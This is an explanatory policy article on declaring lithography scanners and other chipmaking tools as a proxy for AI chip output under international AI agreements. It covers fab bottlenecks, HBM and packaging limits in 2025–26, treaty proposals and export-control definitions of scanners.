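# Declaring lithography scanners and other key chipmaking tools as a proxy for chip output

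## How chips are made and why machines might be declared instead of output

A declaration of chipmaking tools would be a list, given by a state to other states or to an international inspectorate, of the machines on its territory that can make advanced computer chips. The idea is part of a wider discussion about international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). Developing the most capable AI systems takes thousands of specialised processors, known as AI chips, so several proposed agreements would limit the number of these chips or track where they are. Such an agreement needs a figure for how many chips each state makes. A state could report that figure directly, or it could report its machines, from which others could estimate how many chips it is able to make. The accuracy of that estimate depends on what the machines do.

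### From blank wafer to finished package

An AI chip begins as part of a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. Each blank wafer that enters production in a chip factory (a fab) counts as one wafer start, and fabs usually state their capacity in wafer starts per month. The fab builds the circuit up in layers, from the transistors at the bottom to the metal wiring that connects them.

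Most layers go through a similar cycle. A deposition tool lays down a thin film of metal, insulator or semiconductor, sometimes one layer of atoms at a time. Another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive resist. A lithography machine called a scanner then prints the circuit pattern by scanning light through or off a mask, the plate that carries the design of that layer. Each pass of a wafer through a scanner is called an exposure. A chemical developer washes away part of the resist, and an etch tool, usually using a plasma, removes the film wherever the resist no longer covers it. After cleaning, polishing and measurement, the wafer starts the cycle again. An advanced processor needs several dozen patterned layers, and a wafer spends about three months on the line, returning many times to the same groups of machines. Each finished wafer therefore requires a roughly predictable number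 of passes through each group, which makes it possible to estimate wafer output from the machines.

Two kinds of scanner matter for AI chips. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and the Dutch company ASML is their only commercial supplier. Immersion deep ultraviolet (immersion DUV) scanners use 193-nanometre light and a layer of water between lens and wafer, which lets them print finer patterns than a dry lens could. A fab with both kinds keeps EUV for the finest layers. A fab without EUV can still make fine layers by multipatterning, which builds one layer from several exposures, or from one exposure plus extra deposition and etch steps. Similar chips can therefore come from quite different sets of machines. For example, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), export controls have kept EUV machines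 out of China, and the chipmaker SMIC and its main customer Huawei are acquiring and repurposing immersion DUV machines.

A finished wafer holds about sixty dies (individual chips) the size of a large AI processor, and some will be defective. To become an AI chip in the usual sense, a working die still needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. This is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies placed beside the processor. Memory makers produce these dies on separate wafers, in separate fabs, with their own scanners, deposition tools and etch tools. Through-silicon vias (TSVs), which are vertical metal connections through a die, connect the dies in a stack. To make them, an etch tool cuts deep, narrow holes into the silicon, and other tools fill the holes with copper and thin the wafer by grinding its back. Bonding machines then stack the dies, at present mostly with tiny solder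 bumps. Hybrid bonding, a newer technique, joins copper to copper and insulator to insulator without solder.

Packaging combines the processors and memory. In the most common design, sold by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC as CoWoS, packaging machines place the processor and several HBM stacks side by side on a thin slab of very fine wiring, then mount the assembly on a base that fits a circuit board. The packaged chips are then tested and assembled into servers. A shortage of processor wafers, memory stacks or packaging capacity limits the number of finished AI chips, and the group of tools that forms the bottleneck can change from year to year. A count of scanners in processor fabs therefore shows, at best, the capacity to make processor dies.

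### Why output is hard to check

An agreement is ultimately about the number of chips, but that number comes from the chipmaker. Firms guard their wafer starts and their yields (the share of dies that work) for particular products, since rivals and customers could infer costs from them. An outsider who doubts the figure has little evidence to check it against, because a half-idle fab looks much like a busy one from the road. Chips are also small, and Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, point out that manufacturers make millions of AI chips a year, that people can easily carry them off and that most have ordinary civilian uses. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that lost or stolen chips would be difficult to find, since from a distance they look like any other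 computer hardware.

Public sources do not show where most of the frontier AI chips already in use are, or who owns some of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews what the research group Epoch AI could establish from these sources. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million chips worldwide to the company that owned them, but identified the buildings that housed only 15% of the total. Its search targeted large sites, so an inspectorate with legal powers would surely do better. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

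An EUV scanner is about the size of a bus. The newest type costs up to $400 million, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026). AI CERTs, a certification company and so a weaker source, reports that ASML's 2025 accounts include 48 EUV systems and that its planned capacity is at least 60 of the standard type in 2026 and 80 in 2027. If these figures are even roughly right, a list of all the EUV scanners delivered to the world's fabs in a year would fit on a page or two. Concealing 1% of the world's AI chips would mean hiding some 200,000 small objects, whereas a state concealing a scanner would have to hide the machine, the special building around it, and its dealings with the only firm that sells it. The contrast is weaker for deposition and etch tools, which are smaller, cheaper and far more numerous, although a handful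 of firms sell most of those too.

However, a count of machines doesn't show which chips they make, since a scanner can print a smartphone processor as readily as an AI chip. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, acknowledge that some of the same production processes serve both, but say that inspectors can easily tell the finished chips apart, for example by the large HBM capacity of AI chips. Someone who has only a list of machines can't make that check. How good a proxy the list needs to be depends on its use.

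### Three uses of a list of machines

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state declares a fab whose scanners could process at most 100,000 wafers a year.

The list then sets a ceiling on output, so the fab did not finish 150,000 wafers, whatever the company's books show. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that inspectors could take basic measures of a fab, such as its floor area or number of lithography machines, and use them to "bound" the number of chips it can produce. Inspectors could also tell from the presence of EUV machines what kind of chip the plant can make. The great advantage of a ceiling is that nobody needs to know how heavily the machines were used. But the list must be complete, since a single hidden scanner would make the ceiling wrong, and the calculation must use generous assumptions about each machine's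 speed. The ceiling may also be too high to be useful. If the agreement allows the state 30,000 wafers of AI chips and the fab also makes phone processors, a ceiling of 100,000 wafers can't show whether the state kept to its limit.

The same list can serve as a consistency check if the state also declares its output. If the machines could process 100,000 wafers and the state reports 40,000, then either the machines were idle for part of the time, they made something else, or the report is false. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes a hypothetical agreement that would require both declarations. States would report the location, specifications and identifying number of each of their advanced AI chips to an international organisation, and would give the same details "of the machines that make them". Baker uses this example to show that verification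 could rest mainly on methods with precedents in nuclear arms control. He says it is not a policy suggestion, and he leaves open exactly which equipment states would have to report. He also considers how a state might declare its machines honestly but under-report what they make. Inspectors might detect this with instruments on the machines or by monitoring what enters and leaves the fab.

A consistency check requires much more knowledge than a ceiling does, because someone has to estimate how much of the capacity the fab used, and for which products. An overestimate exposes an honest state to accusation, while an underestimate gives a dishonest one room to cheat. But Baker also considers undeclared machines inside declared fabs, and these require no estimate, because an inspector who finds a scanner that is not on the list has found a violation, whatever the scanner has been making.

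The third use is to give warning of future capacity. Machines arrive well before the chips, because a fab takes years to build and a new scanner takes months to install and make ready for production. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early and influential proposal for monitoring AI training, suggests that countries could detect each other's new fabs by monitoring the supply chain for lithography equipment. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues worry about what they call breakout, in which a state leaves the agreement and races to build a prohibited system before others can stop it. Their draft treaty therefore treats machines more strictly than chips. Sales of AI chips between member states would have a presumption of approval, but any transfer of equipment for making them, even between members, would need the consensus of an executive council, whose initial members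 would be the United States and China. This is because AI chips typically last only a few years in use, whereas a fab can produce them for many. A country might join, build up a chip industry under the agreement's protection, and then withdraw. To limit this risk, the council could also cap annual chip production.

Rough numbers are enough for a warning. If a state's scanner count doubles in two years, other states will want to know why, even if nobody can say to within 30% how much each scanner produces. The important information is when each machine was ordered, delivered and put to work, which a count alone omits.

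### What existing proposals ask states to report

None of the published proposals includes a list that would serve all of these uses. Al Ramiah and colleagues come closest. They want an international body to keep a register of equipment and components critical to advanced chip production, backed by mandatory declarations, tamper-resistant records of transfers, and inspections of suppliers and fabs. Their suggested register includes EUV scanners, their optics and lasers, measuring and inspection tools, hybrid bonding machines, and equipment for making HBM and for CoWoS-type packaging. It does not name immersion DUV scanners, or deposition and etch tools. They present the list as open and would update it regularly, so these tools could easily be added. Without them, a fab that relied on multipatterning with DUV scanners could declare no scanners at all. The register is also meant to stop equipment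 from being diverted to secret production, not to measure capacity. Figures for chip output would come from a separate registry to which chipmakers report their own production and sales, and Al Ramiah and colleagues do not propose comparing the two.

Scher and Thiergart propose a supply-chain registry in which key producers would register their plants, not their machines, with a central verifier. Inspectors would check, among other things, that each plant has the manufacturing capacity it claims. The proposal doesn't require a tool count, but this check would come close to one, since inspectors would probably have to look at the equipment. They note that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, and they think tracking critical items such as EUV machines would probably make it feasible to prevent covert chip production for years.

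Article V of the draft superintelligence treaty obliges each state to submit a register of its larger clusters of AI chips, with location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and to update it at least every 90 days. Article VI provides for monitoring of the fabrication of processors and HBM, and of testing, packaging and assembly, but it creates no register of machines and leaves the methods of monitoring to an annex that has not been written. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues recommend starting with these stages and with "key inputs such as EUV lithography machines". *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) similarly lists restrictions on EUV machines, inspections to enforce limits on chip output, and surveillance for new fabs. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, identifies ASML and TSMC as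 points where a few firms control the supply and where verification could concentrate.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. They classify six as tracking chip production, three as providing for fab inspections, and two as controlling exports of fab equipment. Their table has no category for declaring equipment, although Al Ramiah and colleagues call for it in one of the eight. Koopmanschap and Barten's preferred regime would track each new chip from the fab to a monitored data centre. They consider this sufficient for now, because a secret fab could not make frontier AI chips. If dangerous systems came to need less computing power, smaller and simpler fabs would become a threat, and tracking equipment as well as chips would strengthen the regime. They do not think this is urgent, because hidden data centres would escape detection before hidden fabs did.

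This is a reasonable argument against putting machines first, but it depends on somebody being present to record every chip as it leaves a known fab. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and set aside commercial and sovereignty objections. Those objections are likely to be strongest when inspectors want to count chips inside a fab. If a state refuses such access, or grants it years late, a list of machines becomes useful no matter how much computing power a dangerous system needs.

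So far, only researchers seem to have taken up the idea. As of early December 2026, no international agreement or official proposal that included a declaration of chipmaking tools was publicly known. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026) and a dialogue on risks and benefits (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November, their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The same month, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined how far the two countries could cooperate on verification.

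Some agreements among the United States and its partners cover chip supply chains. Digital Policy Alert describes the Pax Silica initiative of December 2025 as an effort to secure the AI and semiconductor supply chain. Ten more countries signed its declaration in June 2026. A nine-government accord of November 2026, reported in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, aims to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China. When legislators have addressed chipmaking machines, they have mostly favoured export controls. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in the US Congress in June would have American agencies seek allied support for denying equipment to key chip fabs and for requiring licences to service the machines already there. A state subject to such controls has a reason not to declare the machines it has managed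 to obtain.

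## Choosing which machines to declare

### The slowest group sets the output

A wafer has to pass through every group of tools on its route, so a production line can finish no more wafers than its slowest group can handle. Farrelly (1998), in *Managing Variation in Near-Constraint Systems*, a thesis based on six months inside an Intel fab, describes what happens when managers start wafers faster than that: the extra wafers pile up in front of the slowest operation, and output stays where it was. If group i can handle Cᵢ wafers a month, the capacity of the line is

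C = min(C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ).

Each Cᵢ is the number of passes the group's machines can perform in a month, divided by the number of passes each finished wafer needs.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state's EUV scanners can support 45,000 wafers a month and its etch tools 60,000, but its packaging plants can handle the dies from only 30,000, so the state can turn only 30,000 wafers a month into AI chips. An inspectorate that knows only about the EUV scanners would estimate 45,000, which overstates the output by half. The state could then add packaging lines for another 15,000 wafers, which would raise its output by half without changing the EUV count. Buying more scanners instead would increase the count but not the output.

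The figure of 45,000 is still a correct ceiling, because the minimum of several numbers can't exceed any one of them. A complete count of any single group therefore gives a valid upper limit, provided nobody can make an AI chip without that group. Counting more groups can only lower the ceiling towards the true figure.

However, the rule describes a steady flow, and dies can wait in storage. In the example, the fab could keep processing 45,000 wafers a month and store the dies that the packaging plants can't take. After a year it would have the dies from 180,000 wafers. If the state then tripled its packaging capacity to 90,000, it could package twice as many wafers as its scanners allow for the next four months. Imports have the same effect. Over a period of T months, the limit on output is therefore the smallest value of

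CᵢT + Sᵢ + Mᵢ,

where Sᵢ is the stock that had already passed stage i when the period began, and Mᵢ is whatever the state imports that has already passed it.

These extra terms can be large. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies for its Ascend AI chips from TSMC, in violation of export controls. Huawei relied on these dies through 2024 and 2025 while SMIC struggled to increase production. Even a complete list of the scanners in China would have missed them.

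### Six criteria for the list

The most basic criterion is whether anyone can make AI chips without the tool, because if they can, counting the tools won't put a ceiling on chip output. EUV scanners don't meet this criterion. SMIC makes Ascend dies without them, and according to Patel and colleagues, even the NXT:1980, an older ASML immersion scanner, can make 7-nanometre-class processors. Immersion DUV scanners do meet it, since even fabs that own EUV machines use immersion for many of the less fine layers. Whether tools for making HBM meet it depends on what counts as an AI chip. A designer could use slower, more ordinary memory instead, though Patel and colleagues consider this unsuitable for leading language models.

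The number of suppliers matters because an inspectorate can check a declaration against one firm's sales records much more easily than against those of twenty. Having few chipmakers can partly make up for having many toolmakers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three firms make HBM and that TSMC dominates the packaging of frontier AI chips, so inspectors would have few sites to visit even if there were many machines. (The Chinese memory maker CXMT is trying to become a fourth HBM producer.) The list is more likely to be complete if there are few machines and they are hard to hide.

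The more a tool is used to make other products, the further the ceiling will be above the actual output of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic (processor) dies. A ceiling based on the scanners in advanced processor fabs would have been about eight times what these firms actually used. The last criterion is whether the tool currently limits output. If it does, the ceiling equals the estimate of capacity.

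The table applies these criteria to the main candidates. The machine counts are rough orders of magnitude, because vendors publish few totals, and several other entries are judgements.

| Criterion | EUV scanners | Immersion DUV scanners | Deposition and etch tools | TSV tools | Bonders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips possible without them? | Yes, but less advanced ones | Not by any route in commercial use | No | Not with HBM | Not with HBM, but older models will do |
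| Suppliers | ASML | ASML and Nikon | A handful of large firms, plus Chinese makers | Mostly the large deposition and etch firms | Several, in Asia and Europe |
| Machines worldwide | Hundreds | Over a thousand | Tens of thousands | Unknown, but far fewer than all etch tools | Unknown, probably thousands |
| Ease of hiding | Very hard | Hard | Moderate | Moderate, as they resemble other etch tools | Fairly easy |
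| Use on other products | High: phones, PCs, ordinary memory | Very high: also sensors and older processors | Nearly all chips | Moderate: image sensors, some packaging | Low for HBM models, higher for others |
| Limited AI chip output in 2025–26? | Disputed; more likely in 2026 than 2025 | Probably not | No clear sign | Possibly, through HBM | Possibly, through HBM or packaging |

No class of tool does well on every criterion. The tools for stacking memory are much closer than scanners to the product that matters for an agreement, but inspectors would have more trouble finding them all.

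### Why lithography is usually the planned limit

The usual argument for counting scanners is that fabs are planned around them. *Lithography Costs*, a textbook chapter, says that lithography tools are often the most expensive in the fab. Even where they are not, a fab needs many of them, because they are used for many layers while most other tools serve only a few steps. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, puts the cheaper machines at $5–10 million each, a small fraction of the price of an EUV scanner. An idle scanner therefore wastes far more money than an idle etch tool, so it makes sense to buy enough of the cheaper machines to keep the scanners busy.

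There is good evidence that fabs follow this logic. In *Scheduling a Real-World Photolithography Area with Constraint Programming*, Deenen, Nuijten and Akcay (2023) write that lithography is generally a fab's bottleneck and that raising its throughput usually raises the whole plant's. Farrelly found that everyone in operations at Intel knew lithography was the constraint, and that managers matched the number of wafers they started each week to its capacity.

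Yet the daily meetings Farrelly attended were about an ion implanter, and hardly ever about lithography, because the implanter broke down often and for unpredictable lengths of time. Ion implanters shoot atoms into the silicon to change its electrical properties. Lithography needed about 150 wafers a day, and wafers took four days on average to reach it from the implanter, so roughly 600 wafers were normally between the two. Lithography could continue through a short breakdown, but a long one could leave the scanners idle.

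In *Fab manufacturing questions*, a thread on the industry forum SemiWiki, one engineer writes that every fab he worked at was organised to make lithography the constraint, but that on about 75% of days the bottleneck was somewhere else. He adds that a cheap etch tool that keeps failing can limit a fab's output for an entire year. Another, who used to design fabs, thinks it is a mistake to create a constraint deliberately, because it leaves everything else underused, and even EUV scanners don't cost more than the rest of the fab combined. He would balance capacity across the tool groups as far as possible. These are recollections on a forum, but published work from Intel is consistent with them. In *On the Use of Simulation in Support of Capital Utilization*, Kalir and Grosbard (2014) call it "non-trivial" to identify a fab's true constraint. They also observe that equipment improves over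 the life of a fab, so planning assumptions may no longer hold once it reaches high-volume production.

This disagreement may matter less for a declaration than it seems. The scanners' capacity equals the line's capacity if lithography is the planned constraint, and is close to it if the fab is balanced. Breakdowns elsewhere lower output, but an inspectorate can treat them as lower scanner utilisation if it can estimate that utilisation. A scanner count is therefore probably a decent guide to wafer capacity within a commercial fab that makes a stable set of products.

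The number of scanners becomes a worse guide to chip output when the products change. Page (2001), in *Forecasting Mix-Sensitive Semiconductor Fabrication Tool Set Requirements under Demand Uncertainty*, studied Intel's planning and found that lithography machines were more sensitive to product mix than any other tools in the fab. In one comparison, an aggressive launch of a mobile processor would have required nine more lithography machines, costing $72 million. The same scanners can therefore support quite different numbers of wafers, depending on what the fab makes.

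The commercial logic can also fail altogether. A firm that expects to lose access to scanners will buy them early, whether or not the rest of its line can use them yet. Patel and colleagues report that SMIC stockpiled considerable amounts of equipment ahead of export controls, and that CXMT stockpiled years' worth in 2024. Stockpiled machines may appear on the list well before they add to output. Memory makers and packaging plants are also mostly separate businesses, or at least separate factories, so a fab's planning does not ensure that they will keep pace with its scanners.

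### What limited AI chip output in 2025 and 2026

The main limit on output seems to have changed at least once for the American designers whose chips TSMC makes. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the main limit was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four big designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and HBM became the tighter constraint. In the second half of 2025, the same four firms used nearly all of the world's HBM. Processor wafers were a less severe constraint, because AI designers could get more of them by outbidding makers of phone and PC chips, without waiting for new capacity. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 and wafers to become a more serious problem as Nvidia's next generation moves to TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

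AI firms' high share of CoWoS and HBM consumption does not by itself show a bottleneck, because hardly anyone else wants either and AI firms would buy nearly all the capacity even in a glut. It is more persuasive that all three memory suppliers had effectively sold out. Epoch AI also cites reports that large customers offered to pay for new production lines at the Korean memory maker SK Hynix, including EUV scanners. The offers to pay for scanners suggest that a memory shortage can be partly a shortage of scanners at memory fabs.

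Sources disagree about how severe the packaging shortage will be in 2026. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* describes the shortage as easing, with the gap between supply and demand narrowing from about 20% early in the year to about 10% by its end, and identifies HBM allocation as the binding limit. Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* uses a similar figure for packaging capacity, 140,000 wafers a month, but stresses that TSMC reaches this rate only at the end of the year. Nvidia has secured about half of the year's projected output, and other designers must compete for the rest in an undersupplied market.

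Industry press reports add processor wafers to the list. By June, TSMC had raised its 3-nanometre capacity to 160,000–175,000 wafers a month and still could not meet demand, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026). Advanced wafers and CoWoS were both short in July (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*) and still short in September (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

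These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because several components can be short at once. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes wafers, packaging and HBM as all tight since 2023. But more of a short component yields more chips only if there are enough of the other components, and the limiting component can differ between customers. Nvidia, which has half the world's CoWoS capacity, may be waiting for memory while a smaller designer waits for packaging. HBM seems the most likely limit on total chip output from mid-2025 onwards, with wafers becoming about as limiting during 2026, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact order.

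Memory makers can also shift their output towards AI without buying more scanners. *Single 32-bit Sub-Channel DDR5 DIMMs* (2026) describes how the three large producers have moved advanced wafer capacity to HBM and server memory. HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, so the shift reduces the total number of bits produced, but the same scanners serve both. The machines that memory makers need to add are those for TSVs and stacking.

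Patel and colleagues think memory limits Huawei's output of AI chips. They put SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and better processes at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026, and calculate that 20,000 a month or fewer would be enough to make millions of Ascend dies. China had acquired about 13 million HBM stacks from abroad, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, and was due to run out around the end of 2025. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000–300,000 chips. With unlimited memory, SMIC's processor capacity would have allowed more than 5 million. On this forecast, an estimate based on SMIC's scanners alone would be too high by a factor of about 17, compared with 1.5 in the invented example.

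IAPS instead calls EUV lithography a major bottleneck for China, and expects Chinese AI chip output in 2026 to be only 1–2% of that of American companies. Both views can be right, because HBM supply limits how many Ascend chips Huawei can finish this year, while the lack of EUV machines limits the quality of each chip and the number SMIC could make if memory were plentiful. But China's case is a strong argument against declaring only EUV scanners. China would have had none to declare, so its calculated ceiling on chip output would have been zero in a year when, by Patel and colleagues' estimate, Huawei was on course to ship 805,000 AI chips.

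### One class or several

Declaring one class of machine would take little work, because inspectors would only have to agree on one definition, visit a limited number of buildings and compare the list with the records of one or two vendors. Each additional class brings new disputes about what counts as a machine and new assumptions about how much each machine can do.

Another advantage of scanners is that their number changes slowly. A fab typically takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. ASML's output can also hold back the whole industry, as its chief executive warned in Tom's Hardware's *Litho Machine Maker Could Be Major Chip Bottleneck Until 2024*. Packaging capacity grows much faster. The benchmarks Epoch AI uses put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000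 at the end of 2025. A year-old packaging declaration would have shown only about half the true capacity. A ceiling on chip output based on scanners stays roughly valid for longer, even if it is too high.

A state producing fewer chips than that ceiling allows can raise its output to the ceiling by expanding its packaging or memory capacity, as in the invented example. For Huawei, on the forecast above, that would mean growing from 300,000 chips a year to 5 million. The scanner count would give other states no warning, since it would already include every scanner involved.

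Declaring only one class of machine also lets a fab substitute other equipment. If only EUV machines are declared, it can move some layers to immersion scanners, freeing EUV capacity for the rest. If all scanners are declared, it can replace some exposures with extra deposition and etch steps. SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Fab Equipment Model*, a commercial forecast of equipment sales, already includes the effect of pattern shaping on EUV demand. This technique stretches printed features with an ion beam, which avoids some second exposures. These methods cost money and often lower yield, so they would probably change the estimate of chip output only modestly, but every change would favour the declaring party.

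Declaring more classes of machine doesn't always improve the estimate. Suppose inspectors know the capacity of each of four classes to within 20%, and the true capacities are about equal. The minimum of their four central estimates will tend to be too low, because it will usually come from the class they underestimated most. An honest state could then appear to produce more than its machines allow. Inspectors can avoid this by using the highest plausible capacity for each class before taking the minimum. That doesn't help against concealment, though. If the declared bonders can support 30,000 wafers a month and the state has hidden an equal number, the tighter ceiling based on bonders is false, while the looser one based on scanners still holds.

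The choice of which classes to add also matters. In the SemiAnalysis model, planned wafer capacity determines the number of exposures, exposures determine the number of scanners, and each lithography pass adds etch, deposition and measurement work. The numbers of different tools in a processor fab therefore rise and fall more or less together, so a count of etch tools can expose a false scanner count but will seldom lower the ceiling by much. Memory and packaging tools can grow in number independently of the processor fab, so counting them gives inspectors information that a scanner count doesn't.

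On balance, the case for declaring several classes of machine is stronger, but the classes should not carry equal weight. EUV and immersion DUV scanners together are the best basis for a firm ceiling. TSV tools are the most useful addition, because HBM can't be made without them and a memory maker needs more of them before it can convert ordinary lines to HBM. Bonders are a weaker choice. Patel and colleagues point out that older models can run more slowly without much effect on cost, so a restriction or count that covers only the newest ones would miss usable capacity. A full count of deposition and etch tools would take the most work and add the least information about the ceiling, so inspectors might do better to check them in a sample of fabs.

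The duty to declare would also have to apply to listed tools in any type of factory. In China, the packaging firms JCET and Tongfu are building their own TSV and stacking capacity to process CXMT's wafers. A list that covered only memory fabs would leave out the packaging firms' machines.

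## Defining a declarable machine and what to record about it

### How export-control lists define a scanner

Before states can declare their scanners, they have to agree which machines count. Export-control lists are a natural starting point because customs officers also have to decide which machines a rule covers. The lists describe immersion DUV scanners by measurable properties rather than by name. Under the European and Dutch rules in force since November 2025, exporting such a scanner from the Netherlands to a country outside the EU requires a licence if the machine meets three conditions. Its light has a wavelength of at least 193 nanometres, it can print features of 45 nanometres or smaller, and its "dedicated chuck overlay" is at most 2.40 nanometres. Overlay is the error in placing one pattern on top of another, and the dedicated-chuck figure applies when the same machine prints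 both patterns.

The lists calculate the smallest printable feature as

K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture,

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle, and K is a constant fixed at 0.25. A modern immersion scanner has an aperture of 1.35, so the result is about 36 nanometres. A dry lens can't have an aperture above 1, so its result is never below 48. The condition is therefore a roundabout way of requiring immersion, and it depends heavily on K. Graphien, in *Litho World & Commerce* (2023), writes under a pseudonym after decades in the chip industry, and points out that the American rules of October 2022 set K at 0.35. This gave 50 nanometres for the same lens, so those rules covered no immersion scanner at all.

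Export controls distinguish immersion models only by overlay. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set two overlay bands in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), one up to 1.50 nanometres and one from there to 2.40. The Dutch list had only the first band until 7 September 2024, when the *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), a regulation published in the government gazette, Staatscourant, added the second. ASML then had to ask the Dutch government instead of the American one for licences to ship its NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, according to its *Announcement* (2024). The United States had claimed control over these models because they contain some American parts, according to Reuters' *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*.

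| ASML machines | Overlay band | Licensing |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | Separate entries | Licence required; none exported to China |
| NXT:2000i and later immersion models | Up to 1.50 nm | Dutch licence since September 2023, on the EU's common list since November 2025; US controls cover all of China |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Above 1.50, up to 2.40 nm | Dutch licence since September 2024; US controls cover only certain buyers in China |
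| NXT:1965Ci | 2.5 nm, outside both bands | Not covered by either overlay band |

According to the Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), officials assess each licence application separately, so a licence requirement is not a ban.

### Why these lines are weak

ASML's product page *TWINSCAN NXT:1965Ci* lists that model's overlay as 2.5 nanometres or better, which is only 0.1 nanometres above the 2.4-nanometre threshold. ASML recommends the model for multipatterning.

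Another problem is that published overlay figures can put the same scanner in different bands. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* gives an overlay of 1.6 nanometres or better, which puts the machine just inside the looser band. But the launch announcement, reprinted in EE Journal's *ASML ships new TWINSCAN NXT immersion lithography platform* (2015), reported 1.2 nanometres, which would put the machine in the stricter one. The gap may only reflect the difference between demonstrated and guaranteed performance. However, Graphien says that a vendor can limit a scanner's overlay performance in software and restore it later, so the same hardware could fall in either band.

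A fab can also get better results from a scanner than its specification suggests. In normal production, a wafer can go to any of several matched scanners, which nearly doubles the overlay error compared with using one machine throughout. Graphien describes how a fab can keep the difficult layers on one machine, measure more points on each wafer, run the scanner more slowly, or strip and reprint layers that come out badly. These methods use up capacity but don't require a better scanner.

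SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by 2022 without using EUV machines. According to Reuters, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in September 2024 that Chinese firms would also be able to make 5-nanometre and eventually 3-nanometre chips with DUV tools, but that yields would be too low for this to be profitable. A state that badly wants AI chips may be willing to produce them at a loss.

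Some of the gaps exist because the rules depend on who is buying the machine. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that American controls bar the best immersion scanners from all of China but bar less advanced ones only from specific firms. Other Chinese firms can buy the less advanced scanners freely, and a barred firm may obtain them illegally from one of those firms. A declaration can avoid this problem by covering a machine no matter who owns it.

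### Defining tools by what they can do

Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute propose controlling lithography tools by what they can produce, not by the chip generation or use that the buyer declares. Regulators would set thresholds for properties such as wavelength, aperture, overlay and immersion. Officials would then not have to judge every application or prove that someone knew of an intended misuse. The existing lists use most of these properties, so the main change would be to drop the conditions about buyers and uses. Fedasiuk and Torres don't suggest values for the thresholds, and a new overlay threshold would have the same weaknesses as the current ones.

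The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, avoids thresholds by covering "all deep ultraviolet immersion photolithography machines" (Bits&Chips, *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*). In late November 2026, its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, and the Dutch trade minister told parliament that it went "far, far too far" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

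Such a wide definition covers many factories that make no AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* notes that DUV machines are standard for making car and industrial chips. BIS retreated from a broad approach for this reason in December 2024, when its rule in the Federal Register (2024) moved the looser overlay band to a new category for tools that help make advanced chips but also have legitimate uses in making older ones. BIS had made a similar choice for deposition tools in 2023, when it replaced "capable of" with phrases such as "designed for" in several entries because the original wording might have covered equipment for older chips.

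A wide definition in an export control can lose toolmakers sales, and ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. A declaration stops no sales, but it burdens companies with paperwork, inspections and the exposure of commercial information. The paperwork is probably the smallest burden. When the Dutch government added the looser overlay band, it expected nine licence applications at once and five a year afterwards, at a yearly cost to industry of €15,000–25,000. Declaring every machine in use would cost more, but still little compared with the price of a scanner. Chipmakers are more likely to object to inspectors learning how they have equipped their fabs.

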